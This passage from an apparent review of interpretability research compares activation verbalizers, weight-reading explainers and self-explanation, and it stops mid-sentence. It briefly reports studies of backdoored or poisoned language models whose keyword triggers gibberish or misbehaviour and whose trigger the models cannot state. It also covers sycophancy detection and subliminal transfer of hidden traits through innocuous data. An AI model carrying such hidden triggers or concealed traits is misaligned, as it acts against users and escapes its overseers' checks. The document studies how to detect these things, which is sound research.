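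For the six messages from the shop, the average activation is (1.5, 1.5), and guessing it every time gives squared errors that add up to 11. (Real NLAs first rescale every activation to length 1, which this example leaves out.) If the verbalizer writes only "complaint" or "thank-you note", the reconstructor's best guesses are the group averages, (2, 2) and (1, 1). The errors then add up to 8, and the FVE is 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27. If the verbalizer instead writes which of the two neurons is higher, or that they are equal, the best guesses are (2.5, 0.5), (0.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The errors then add up to 3, and the FVE is about 0.73. The second description has a much higher FVE, but it gives no information about whether a message is a complaint or a thank-you note, because each of its three groups contains one of each.

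Training therefore favours whatever accounts for most of the variation between activations. A distinction that strongly affects the subject's behaviour but changes the activation only slightly may be part of the 20–40% of the variance that finished NLAs leave unexplained.

Still, an NLA can turn up distinctions that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from subtle cues in the message that the user's first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. A supervised verbalizer could have found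 this too, but only if someone had asked about the user's native language.

In the published NLA method, neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor is larger than the subject. Both start as copies of it, and the reconstructor leaves out the later layers. Activation oracles also start as copies of the models they read. Some NLAs did involve a more capable model, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries even when the subject was the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. But Opus summarised the text without seeing any activations, so it passed on a style and some knowledge of what texts are about. The success of NLAs is therefore not evidence that a larger model can read a smaller one's activations, which has to be tested by varying the explainer's size.

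### Reading the weights

A third approach gives the explainer the subject's weights instead of its activations. The weights are the subject's parameters, written out as a long list of numbers. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, reported in November that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could interpret a network this way. His example came from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had published the day before. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises the post's claims about reading weights. According to that summary, a general-purpose model could name the game a small network had learned to play, the shape an image-generating network draws, and the language a tiny language model was trained on, but it could not tell from weights alone which of two language models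 was sycophantic.

The explainers are among the strongest models available, while the game-playing networks have only about 17,000 weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the reading experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each read four game-playing networks three times and named the right game in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they had not simply been guessing popular games. Qwen 3.8 27B was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. Willison's success is therefore real, but the model does not achieve it reliably. The replication was a three-day project, and nobody has independently reviewed its code, which the tested models largely wrote.

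Goworek and colleagues trace most of this success to the first layer. Every network receives the game as a set of 10 × 10 grids, one for each kind of object, such as obstacles or rewards. Each weight in the first layer therefore corresponds to a known square and kind of object. If an object never appeared in a square during training, the weights for that pairing keep their small initial values, so the sizes of the weights form a rough map of the game. A person can see the paddle or the maze in a simple heatmap of these sizes.

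To test whether the explainer could go beyond the map, they trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. But it concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them, and it mistook the hitting action for one the player avoids. In another game, "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving the player. Astra worked this out in one run of three, reasoning that a player who never leaves the middle row must use those actions for something else. In its errors, Astra got the subject matter right but missed the rule that decides what the network does, which is like describing a feature as "refund requests" when it fires only on late ones.

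It did much better on a network that a language model had written. Astra can also produce weights directly, without training, and Goworek and colleagues gave one of its networks for the game Breakout to Astra and Opus 5.5. Each translated the network into a Python program; they could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. This meets the definition of an articulation, though in Python instead of English, because someone with only the program could predict all those moves. But the network was already close to a program. Its units behaved like on/off switches, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights. The result shows that a strong model can recover a short rule from weights that encode one.

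Other tests also suggest that reading weights works best on small, simple networks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested models on *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks on reading and changing weights, and found that the best models could read small networks but could not yet repair language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes one model's unaided reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning the model did sums on nearby weights and filled in the rest from general knowledge, without tracing a signal through the whole network.

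Language models are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained two 190-million-parameter models and poisoned one throughout training so that a keyword made it write gibberish. Astra, reading the weights as text and running no code, picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs. Each time, it cited a few rare tokens whose embeddings had changed during training in only one model, and it mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra detected a real difference every time, but it never found the keyword or described its effect.

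## Whether a larger explainer does better

Larger explainers do better when they work from activating passages, but Paulo and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 70 billion parameters. Three studies of explainers that read activations have changed the explainer while keeping the subject fixed. No larger explainer clearly outperformed the subject model used as its own explainer. Larger explainers did about as well in some comparisons and clearly worse in others.

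### Why size might help, and why it might not

An explainer can describe a network only in terms of distinctions it can make itself. A larger model has more concepts, so it should less often lack the one a description requires.

A stronger argument is that the larger model may already contain the smaller one's distinctions. Two networks trained to predict similar text learn from the same regularities and may represent them in similar ways, an idea researchers call universality. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models' representations also become more alike as the models become more capable. If both ideas are right, most features of a small model have a counterpart in a larger one, which the explainer only has to find and describe.

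Barez and colleagues list both ideas among the field's core hypotheses, and there is some evidence for them. Meng and colleagues cite studies that found similar local geometry in different language models at similar depths, and similar SAE features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear map from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. They compared how strongly the same features fired in the two models on the same passages, and found an average correlation of 0.54. That is a lot of shared structure for networks of such different sizes, but it leaves much of the smaller model's behaviour unmatched.

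The unmatched part may matter most to someone checking a small model for mistakes. Suppose the shop's network is bad at estimating delays, and its "late refund" feature also fires on any refund request that mentions a birthday, even if the purchase was last week. That category is of little use to a larger model, whose nearest direction may be lateness itself. The larger model would then describe the feature as "late refund requests", which is its own cleaner distinction rather than the small network's, and leave out the error.

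The main argument against a larger explainer is that it must first translate the subject's activations, while a copy of the subject can use them as they are. Li and colleagues turn this into a testable claim, the privileged access hypothesis. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. They use "its own" loosely, since the explainer starts as a copy of the subject but training changes only the explainer.

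A self-explainer's advantage might come from being the same model as the subject, or only from having similar activations. If similar activations are enough, a closely related model should explain the subject just as well.

### An 8-billion-parameter explainer against one with 70 billion

Li and colleagues trained five models to explain Llama 3.1 8B: the model itself, its instruction-tuned version, the slightly older Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 8B, which comes from a different company. They chose models that differed from Llama 3.1 8B in as few respects as possible. Each explainer received the direction of an SAE feature in place of a word and learned to write the feature's Neuronpedia description.

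The 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions and the subject's have 4,096, so each direction first went through a linear map. The researchers trained the map together with the explainer, starting either from random values or from a map they had already fitted to match the two models' activations on ordinary text.

The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. A judge model rated how well each description agreed with Neuronpedia's, and the researchers computed simulation scores. They also tested the explainers on two kinds of input absent from training: whole activations, and differences between the activations for two related prompts. All scores below are out of 100, with standard errors of at most 1 point.

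| Explainer | SAE features, judge | SAE features, simulation | Whole activations, simulation | Activation differences, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fitted map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
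| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Untrained copy of the subject | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On SAE features, the 70B model with the fitted map almost matches the self-explainer, scoring two points lower with the judge and level with it in simulation. On whole activations, it scores 16 points lower. The researchers trained the 70B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights, but this does not account for the gap, since a self-explainer trained with LoRA scored 50.6 on whole activations.

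The 70B model did worse on whole activations than an untrained copy of the subject, although the copy's score is inflated because it comes from the best of five insertion strengths. A simple lookup, which copies the description of the training feature most similar to the new vector, also beat the 70B model, with a score of 38.9. One possible reason is that the 70B model learned which descriptions go with which SAE directions without learning to read the subject's space more generally. A high score on new features from an SAE the explainer was trained on would then be weak evidence that it can read the subject.

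The judge's scores are also less precise than they look, because many of the Neuronpedia reference descriptions are wrong or vague. A person reviewed 100 outputs that had received the lowest score and found that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer, while about 43 had scored low because of poor reference descriptions. In simulation, the self-explainer's descriptions scored higher than the references it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), so a description that matches the reference isn't always better.

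### Similar activations matter more than being the same model

Llama 3 8B, a different model from the subject, explained the subject as well as the subject's own copy did on all four measures. This is evidence that an explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the subject. It fits the idea that similar activations are enough, since the two models' activation patterns correlate at 0.94. Networks trained separately from random starting values would rarely correlate so strongly, so these two probably share much of their training. The result shows that a very similar model can replace the subject as explainer, but not that an independently trained one can.

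Li and colleagues found that explainers more similar to the subject generally scored higher. The instruction-tuned version has a correlation of 0.89 with the subject, the 70B model has 0.54 after the fitted map, and Qwen3 8B has almost none. Comparing the two versions of the 70B model is more informative because they have the same size and general ability. Starting from the fitted map instead of a random one raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1 and the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so better translation alone can make a large difference.

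A dissimilar explainer also needs more training data. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the full set, the self-explainer reached 71% of its final judge score. Qwen3 8B reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower than the self-explainer's. A comparison with little training data will therefore understate how well a dissimilar explainer might do with more.

Similarity is only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its own copy scored 43.5 with the judge, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. The tuned version's activations may differ slightly from the subject's, but the gains from tuning more than made up for any difference. Llama 3.1 8B, from another family, scored 34.5. The strict form of the hypothesis fails for Gemma, since another model explained the subject better than its own copy did. Because the two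 Gemma models are the same size, this is evidence that general ability helps, but it doesn't show whether more parameters would.

Li and colleagues also found that models explained themselves better than another model did on two tasks about behaviour, but much of this advantage did not come from reading activations. In the first task, an explainer had to predict how the subject's answer would change after researchers copied an activation into it from a run on a different prompt. Qwen3 8B predicted its own outcomes exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's in 54.1%. A Qwen explainer trained without the activation in its input still scored 59.9%, ahead of a Llama explainer that did receive it. The pattern was the same with the roles reversed, where Llama scored 48.6% on itself with the activation and 45.2% without it, while Qwen scored 41.7% on Llama.

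Over half of each model's lead on that task therefore remained without the activation. A likely reason is that a copy of the subject tends to give the same answers, so it can predict them from the prompt. In the second task, the explainer received no activation and had to predict what the subject would answer if a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. Qwen scored 83.4% on itself, compared with Llama's 58.1%. Tending to answer as the subject does helps an explainer predict the subject's answers, but it doesn't help it describe an unfamiliar feature direction.

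### Larger explainers from another family

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) varies the explainer's size more systematically. Its subjects and explainers can come from different companies. An adapter connects them. This small trained network turns one activation into several vectors, which the explainer takes as input in place of words. Training first adjusts only the adapter, so that the unmodified explainer can reproduce the original text. It then adjusts the adapter and a set of LoRA parameters in the explainer together, so that the explainer can answer questions about the text, such as "What was this person's profession?" The explainer receives the question and the activation but not the text, which is at most 64 tokens long.

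The researchers trained four explainers from the Qwen3 family to explain Llama 3.1 8B. They used four measures to compare the explainers' answers to 1,500 questions with written reference answers. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, using vectors a language model assigns to the words. The other three count overlapping words, word sequences or characters.

| Explainer | Word overlap (F1) | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
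|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.379 |

Within the Qwen family, larger explainers generally do better. In the paper's reported scores, the 8B model beats the 4B model on three of these measures and trails it by only 0.001 on BERTScore, although the paper's discussion describes the 8B model as worse on all of them. Most of the improvement comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, where the explainer is smaller than the subject.

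Only the 14B model is larger than the subject. It scores 0.009 to 0.012 higher than the self-explainer on all four measures, but no published significance test covers this comparison. The researchers did test the self-explainer against the 4B model, which it beat on BERTScore by 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.020. If the comparison with the 14B model is about as noisy, the 14B model's lead of 0.009 has an interval of about −0.001 to 0.019. The larger explainer may be slightly better, but the difference could also be due to chance.

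A compressed version of Qwen3 14B wrote the questions and reference answers, so the 14B explainer may have scored higher partly because its wording is similar to that of the references. To rule this out, a different model would have to write the references.

Larger explainers may also be better at guessing. A model asked for a person's profession can do fairly well by naming a common one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes controls that show how much guessing can contribute. The unmodified explainer did poorly without any activation, and feeding it the output of an untrained adapter did not help. Adding the trained LoRA parameters, still without an activation, substantially improved its answers about things like tone and topic, but only the full system did well on facts and summaries. The activation therefore matters, but part of the full system's score doesn't depend on it. Subtracting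 the no-activation score from that score at each explainer size would show whether larger explainers read activations better or just guess better.

The type of question also matters. For the Llama subject, the self-explainer's BERTScore on factual questions was 0.421, compared with 0.402 for the 4B Qwen model. On summaries and classification questions, their scores were within 0.003. Translation between models seems to preserve the general topic better than details. Details, which a description of the late-refund feature depends on, are hard to recover even without translation between families. When two judge models checked 50 of the system's answers to factual questions against the source texts, they rated the topic at least partly right in 64–70% of cases and the details in only 24–30%.

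These experiments also give some reason to doubt that the explainer needs to be larger. The 4B Qwen explainer scored highest on activations from Yi 1.5 34B, a subject more than eight times its size, with a BERTScore of 0.377, compared with 0.354 on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers suggest that some models' activations are easier to align with the explainer, regardless of the models' size.

### A 27-billion-parameter explainer for smaller models

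Meng and colleagues come closest to testing a large capacity gap. They trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to describe its own SAE features, and then gave it features from the 1B and 4B versions through fitted linear maps. They compared it with verbalizers made from the two small models themselves. A judge model decided whether each description agreed with Neuronpedia's. On 1,000 features whose reference descriptions had passed a strict quality filter, these shares agreed:

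| Subject | Its own verbalizer | 27B verbalizer with a map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.7% | 17.4% | +2.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4% | 32.1% | −7.3 points |

Meng and colleagues take the first row as a sign that a small model can benefit from a larger model's ability to describe features. To see how much of each difference could be chance, treat the two scores in a row as independent proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* features. The standard error of their difference is

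√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With *n* = 1,000, this comes to 1.6 points for the 1B subject and 2.1 points for the 4B subject. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 5.9 points for the gain and from 3.1 to 11.5 points for the loss. Only the loss is clear, because the interval for the gain includes zero. Both verbalizers described the same features, so pairing their results could give narrower intervals, but that would require the result for each feature.

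Meng and colleagues also report two other test sets, which had results in the same direction. Across all three sets, which total 2,200 features per subject, the gain for the 1B subject shrinks to 1.8 points (standard error 1.2), and the loss for the 4B subject is 6.1 points (standard error 1.5).

These calculations cover only the choice of features. Each verbalizer was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. The 27B model also trained on 48,000 of its own features, while each small model trained on 24,000. The extra data raised the 27B model's score on its own features from 50.6% to 56.1%, so the small gain for the 1B subject could come from data instead of size. The small models had the advantage of training on features from the same SAE as the test features, while the 27B model did not train on labelled features from either small model.

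The two subjects differ mainly in how good their own verbalizers were. The 1B model described its features poorly, so a more capable explainer could do better even with imperfect translation. The 4B model described its features much better, and the information lost in translating them for the 27B model outweighed any benefit from the larger model's extra ability. This pattern would explain why a larger explainer can help in one case and hurt in another, but two subjects are too few to establish it.

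Larger models do seem to do better when they explain their own features, which requires no translation. Three Gemma models were each trained on 12,000 features and read layers about a quarter to a third of the way through the network. They matched the reference descriptions of their own features in 14.6%, 35.2% and 49.2% of cases, from smallest to largest. But the model being explained also gets larger in this comparison, and each model has a different SAE, so the larger models' features may be easier to describe.

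### Explaining decisions without reading activations

The same question arises when a model explains a decision in ordinary text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well such explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two attributes, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

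(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced the self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer to the original question. The self-explanations consistently helped more, even when the outside model was stronger. This agrees with the advantage found for verbalizers and extends it to cases where nobody reads activations. An outside model can explain its own answer, but the original model may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

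The advantage could arise without introspection, since a model might describe its own criteria well just because it weighs chest pain and age the same way each time. Comparing its explanations with those of a closely related model, as the Llama 3 8B experiment did, would help distinguish a general similarity in behaviour from information available only to the model itself. Self-explanations can also be badly wrong. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

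Other results are less favourable to introspection. Li and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models have access to their own internals or are just good at learning patterns that predict their behaviour. They cite *Language Models Fail to Introspect about Their Knowledge of Language*, a 2025 paper by Song, Hu and Mahowald. According to Meng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but not reliably.

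Without training, a model also has little advantage in explaining itself. Before training, Qwen3 8B correctly predicted the effect of activation changes on its own answers 5% of the time. The 27B Gemma matched 1.2% of the reference descriptions for its own features before training and 41.3% after training on 1,500 examples. A model usually has to learn how to put whatever information it has about itself into words, and a closely related model may then be able to learn the same thing.

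### Separating ability from alignment

Changing the explainer usually changes both its general ability and how closely its activations match the subject's. The comparison of two different maps with the same 70B model is a rare exception, since only the match differs. A test of ability would need a larger explainer whose activations match the subject's as closely as a smaller explainer's do.

A researcher could approximate this by training several 8B explainers, the same size as the subject, with different degrees of similarity to it, and plotting their scores against similarity. A 70B explainer that scored above that curve would be benefiting from its size. The figures from Li and colleagues allow a crude version of this comparison. On whole activations, Qwen3 8B scored 21.1 with a similarity near 0, and the instruction-tuned Llama scored 46.9 with a similarity of 0.89. A straight line between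 those points gives 36.9 at the 70B model's similarity of 0.54, but the 70B model scored 33.8, so size seems to have added nothing.

But the researchers also measured similarity by comparing the two models' activations directly, which gives 0.21 for the 70B model and 0.85 for the instruction-tuned Llama. With these values, the line predicts 27.6 for the 70B model, so the model seems to have gained six points from its size. Two data points are not enough to determine a curve, and even whether size seems to help or hurt depends on how one measures similarity.

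Researchers can also test where a particular distinction gets lost. Suppose a large explainer reads a late refund request, and a researcher asks it to describe its own activation. If it mentions the delay there but omits it when given the small model's activation through a map, the map is the likely cause. If it omits the delay in both cases, a better map probably won't help. This test works only for distinctions people can already state, but running it on a set of them could show which problem is more common.

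Any of these comparisons would need equal training data, several training runs and more test features. A study that treated the two scores as independent would need about 2,900 features, instead of 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain as small as the 2.7 points reported for the 1B Gemma model. It would also help to test each size of explainer with both kinds of input, passages and activations.

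## Why a distinction can be computed and still not be stated

A description can miss what a network computes for at least four reasons. The distinction may have no short description in any vocabulary. It may be simple but depend on a concept for which people have no word. The words may exist, but the explainer may fail to find them. Or training may have taught the explainer to ignore information in its input. In every case the result is a vague or wrong phrase. For example, if an explainer describes a late refund request without mentioning the delay, it may need a better map or more training, or the delay may take too many words to state. A larger explainer would help mainly when the words exist and a smaller one can't find them.

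### How many words a boundary takes

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues described has about 131,000 features per layer, and picking one item from a list of 131,072 takes log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. If a writer chooses each word of a description freely from 1,024 equally likely words, each word carries 10 bits, so two words are enough to pick out any feature on the list.

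Describing a direction to someone who doesn't have the list takes far more words. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If 4 bits are enough for each coordinate, an arbitrary direction takes 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bits, or over 1,600 words at 10 bits per word. Clever phrasing can shorten the description of some directions but not most, because there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible directions at this precision, and 20-word descriptions can pick out at most 2²⁰⁰ of them.

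The two-word name "feature 48,213" can be short because the writer and the reader already have the list of features. Writing out that list would take 131,072 × 16,384 bits, or about 270 megabytes. A reader without the list learns nothing from the name, so such a name is not an articulation. "Refund requests made more than 30 days after purchase" also picks items from a list, but the reader already has that list, which is the English vocabulary. The phrase can be short because English already has concepts that divide messages in nearly the same way as the network.

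The figure of 1,600 words may be too high, because a description only has to reproduce the division on inputs that occur. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 messages. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 messages from 1,000, so 78 bits, or eight words, would identify the right ten. But those eight words could not be used to predict whether the feature fires on the next message. If the feature fires at the same rate on a million messages, listing the ones that activate it takes about 81,000 bits, far more than specifying the direction does. Unlike a list, a rule does not grow with the data, but whether a short rule exists depends on how regular the division is.

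### A boundary with a short formula, and one without

Some boundaries that look complicated are very regular. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. A table of answers for all 12,769 possible pairs would take about 87,000 bits. The network has over 200,000 parameters.

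By analysing the weights and activations, the researchers found that the network treats each number as an angle. For a number *a*, it computes the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It does the same for *b*, and then combines the results to get the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*). Its score for each possible answer *c* is roughly

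Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where αₖ is a weight for each term. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, so if all the weights are 1, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2. Nanda and colleagues reported that these five terms account for about 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

This description is very short for what it covers. Choosing five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes 22 bits, or two to three words, and the rest is school trigonometry. The boundary can be compressed because one operation produces all 12,769 answers.

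"It adds modulo 113" is even shorter, but it describes only the answers and would also fit a network that had memorised the whole table. This network first memorised its training examples and only later came to rely on the angles. It gave the same answers on those examples at both stages, but only the later method has a short description.

Image classifiers rely on patterns that seem to have no such formula. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of each training photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen category. They then labelled the photograph with that category, so a dog might be labelled "cat", and most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs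 correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. In a stricter version, every image received the label of the next category on the list, so the label never matched what a person could see, and a network trained on those images still scored 44%.

The tiny changes therefore carry information about what is in a photograph, and networks use it. Nobody can see these patterns, let alone put them into words. They may consist of thousands of weak correlations between pixels, and a full description could then be nearly as long as a description of an arbitrary direction.

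An unreadable pattern can have a short description. The weights of the modular-addition network were unreadable until someone rewrote them in terms of frequencies. Computer scientists have proved that no program can find the length of the shortest description of every object, so no general procedure can determine whether a pattern has a short one. Researchers can show that a short description exists by producing one, but if they don't find one, they may have looked in the wrong vocabulary.

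### Concepts without a word

A vocabulary can also lack a single useful word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models have different concepts and that researchers should coin new words for the ones that don't match. A new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

A phrase can often stand in for a missing word. The shop's network might group late refund requests with those that mention a birthday. English has no word for that group, but "late refund requests, or any that mention a birthday" describes it in nine words. A missing word matters more when the concept takes a page to explain and comes up constantly. A new word then saves space because the writer has to explain the concept only once.

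*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, on examples of a concept such as flattery or wrong answers. The word could then be used in prompts like any other. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates can hold 16,384 bits at 4 bits each, so one word can carry a distinction that would otherwise take pages to describe.

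A person can't read the embedding, so the researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such descriptions by putting them into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed even though they contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader. Hewitt and colleagues call these words machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass a test that uses a model to interpret it and still be useless to a person. Simulation scores carry the same risk because they also rely on a model to interpret the description.

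### Rules a model follows but cannot write down

An explainer can fail to describe a distinction even when a short description in ordinary words exists. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) measured how often this happens with rules as simple as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each prompt listed strings of five words, marked true or false according to such a rule. The model then had to mark a new string, choose the rule from two options, or write the rule in its own words.

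The researchers slightly altered some of the new strings, for example by adding a misspelling or changing the case, to check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one. They accepted any written rule that matched the model's behaviour on both ordinary and altered strings, even if it was not the one they had in mind. They tested four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the three rules each model followed best.

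| Model | Marks ordinary strings | Marks altered strings | Chooses the rule from two | Writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest GPT-3) | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

The smaller models' low scores on altered strings suggest that they weren't quite following the rule, so perhaps they had no simple rule to state. This explanation fits the largest GPT-3 less well, because it marked 90% of altered strings correctly but did no better than chance at choosing between two rules. GPT-4 was also trained to follow instructions, so its size may not be the only reason for its much higher score.

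Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 until it marked over 90% of both kinds of string correctly for ten rules. When asked to write the rules, it failed all 200 times. They trained it further on correct statements of the other rules, but it still scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. A few words are enough to state each rule, so description length can't explain the failures. The training may explain some of the failures, since ten rules give the model little variety to learn from.

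Success on this test is harder to interpret than failure. A model that writes the right rule may have worked it out from the examples in the prompt, without drawing on whatever it used to mark the strings. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an experiment that applies GPT-4's stated rule and compares the results with the model's own classifications. It also reports that people in an earlier experiment generally described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person can use but not put into words.

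GPT-3 is now an old model, and later studies have used different tasks, so they aren't direct replications. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 and models from the Claude and Gemini families could state the rule behind puzzles made of coloured grids. They gave the intended rule in 56–60% of cases, an unintended rule that was still correct for the puzzle in 19–36%, and an incorrect rule in 8–19%. These models can usually find a rule that fits the examples, but several rules may fit, just as "refund requests" fits every message in the late-refund example. The answers also varied between runs. A model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs on only 54–56% of puzzles.

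*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) measured how well players of text games state the hidden rules and how efficiently they play. The correlation between the two was 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, and 0.85 for people. Playing well is therefore a weaker sign that a model can state the rules than that a person can. Some models may have succeeded without learning a rule, for example by looking up similar earlier cases.

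Other experiments show models stating things that never appeared in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify that city as Paris, although no training example did so. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on economic decisions that always favoured the riskier option, without any text describing that preference. When asked about themselves, the models said they were risk-seeking.

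These results are compatible with GPT-3's failures. "Paris" and "risk-seeking" are concepts the models already had, with names and many connections to other knowledge, so training may only have had to link the new data to one of them. The models were also newer than GPT-3, though they still did poorly when the answer was an arbitrary detail. Betley and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes detect that they had a trigger, but by default they could not write it out.

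### Traits that pass through data unnoticed

A trait can pass from one model to another through data in which neither people nor models can find it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers, which contain no reference to cats. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists sometimes comes to favour cats too. Researchers have found the effect in several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

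The transfer works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two networks have the same starting parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. What the student learns therefore depends on its own parameters as well as on the numbers, so a description of the number lists alone might not include "cats".

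*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues also put hundreds or thousands of training examples into the student's prompt, and the student still couldn't name the trait. The 2026 study compared the model's average activations on number lists from a teacher that had a favourite animal with those on ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animal. The researchers then computed gradients, which show how training on the lists would push the activations. These partly revealed the animal, but the strength of the signal varied between models. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt, the gradients didn't reveal the animal at all. The researchers say they would have been unlikely to interpret the signal without knowing in advance which directions to look for.

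The data do contain a faint trace. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model write number lists under the instruction to love owls or to love trains. He then took the base model, the version before any training as an assistant, and measured how probable it found each list *x* after two different introductions. One described an assistant that loves owls and the other an assistant that loves trains. The score for the list is

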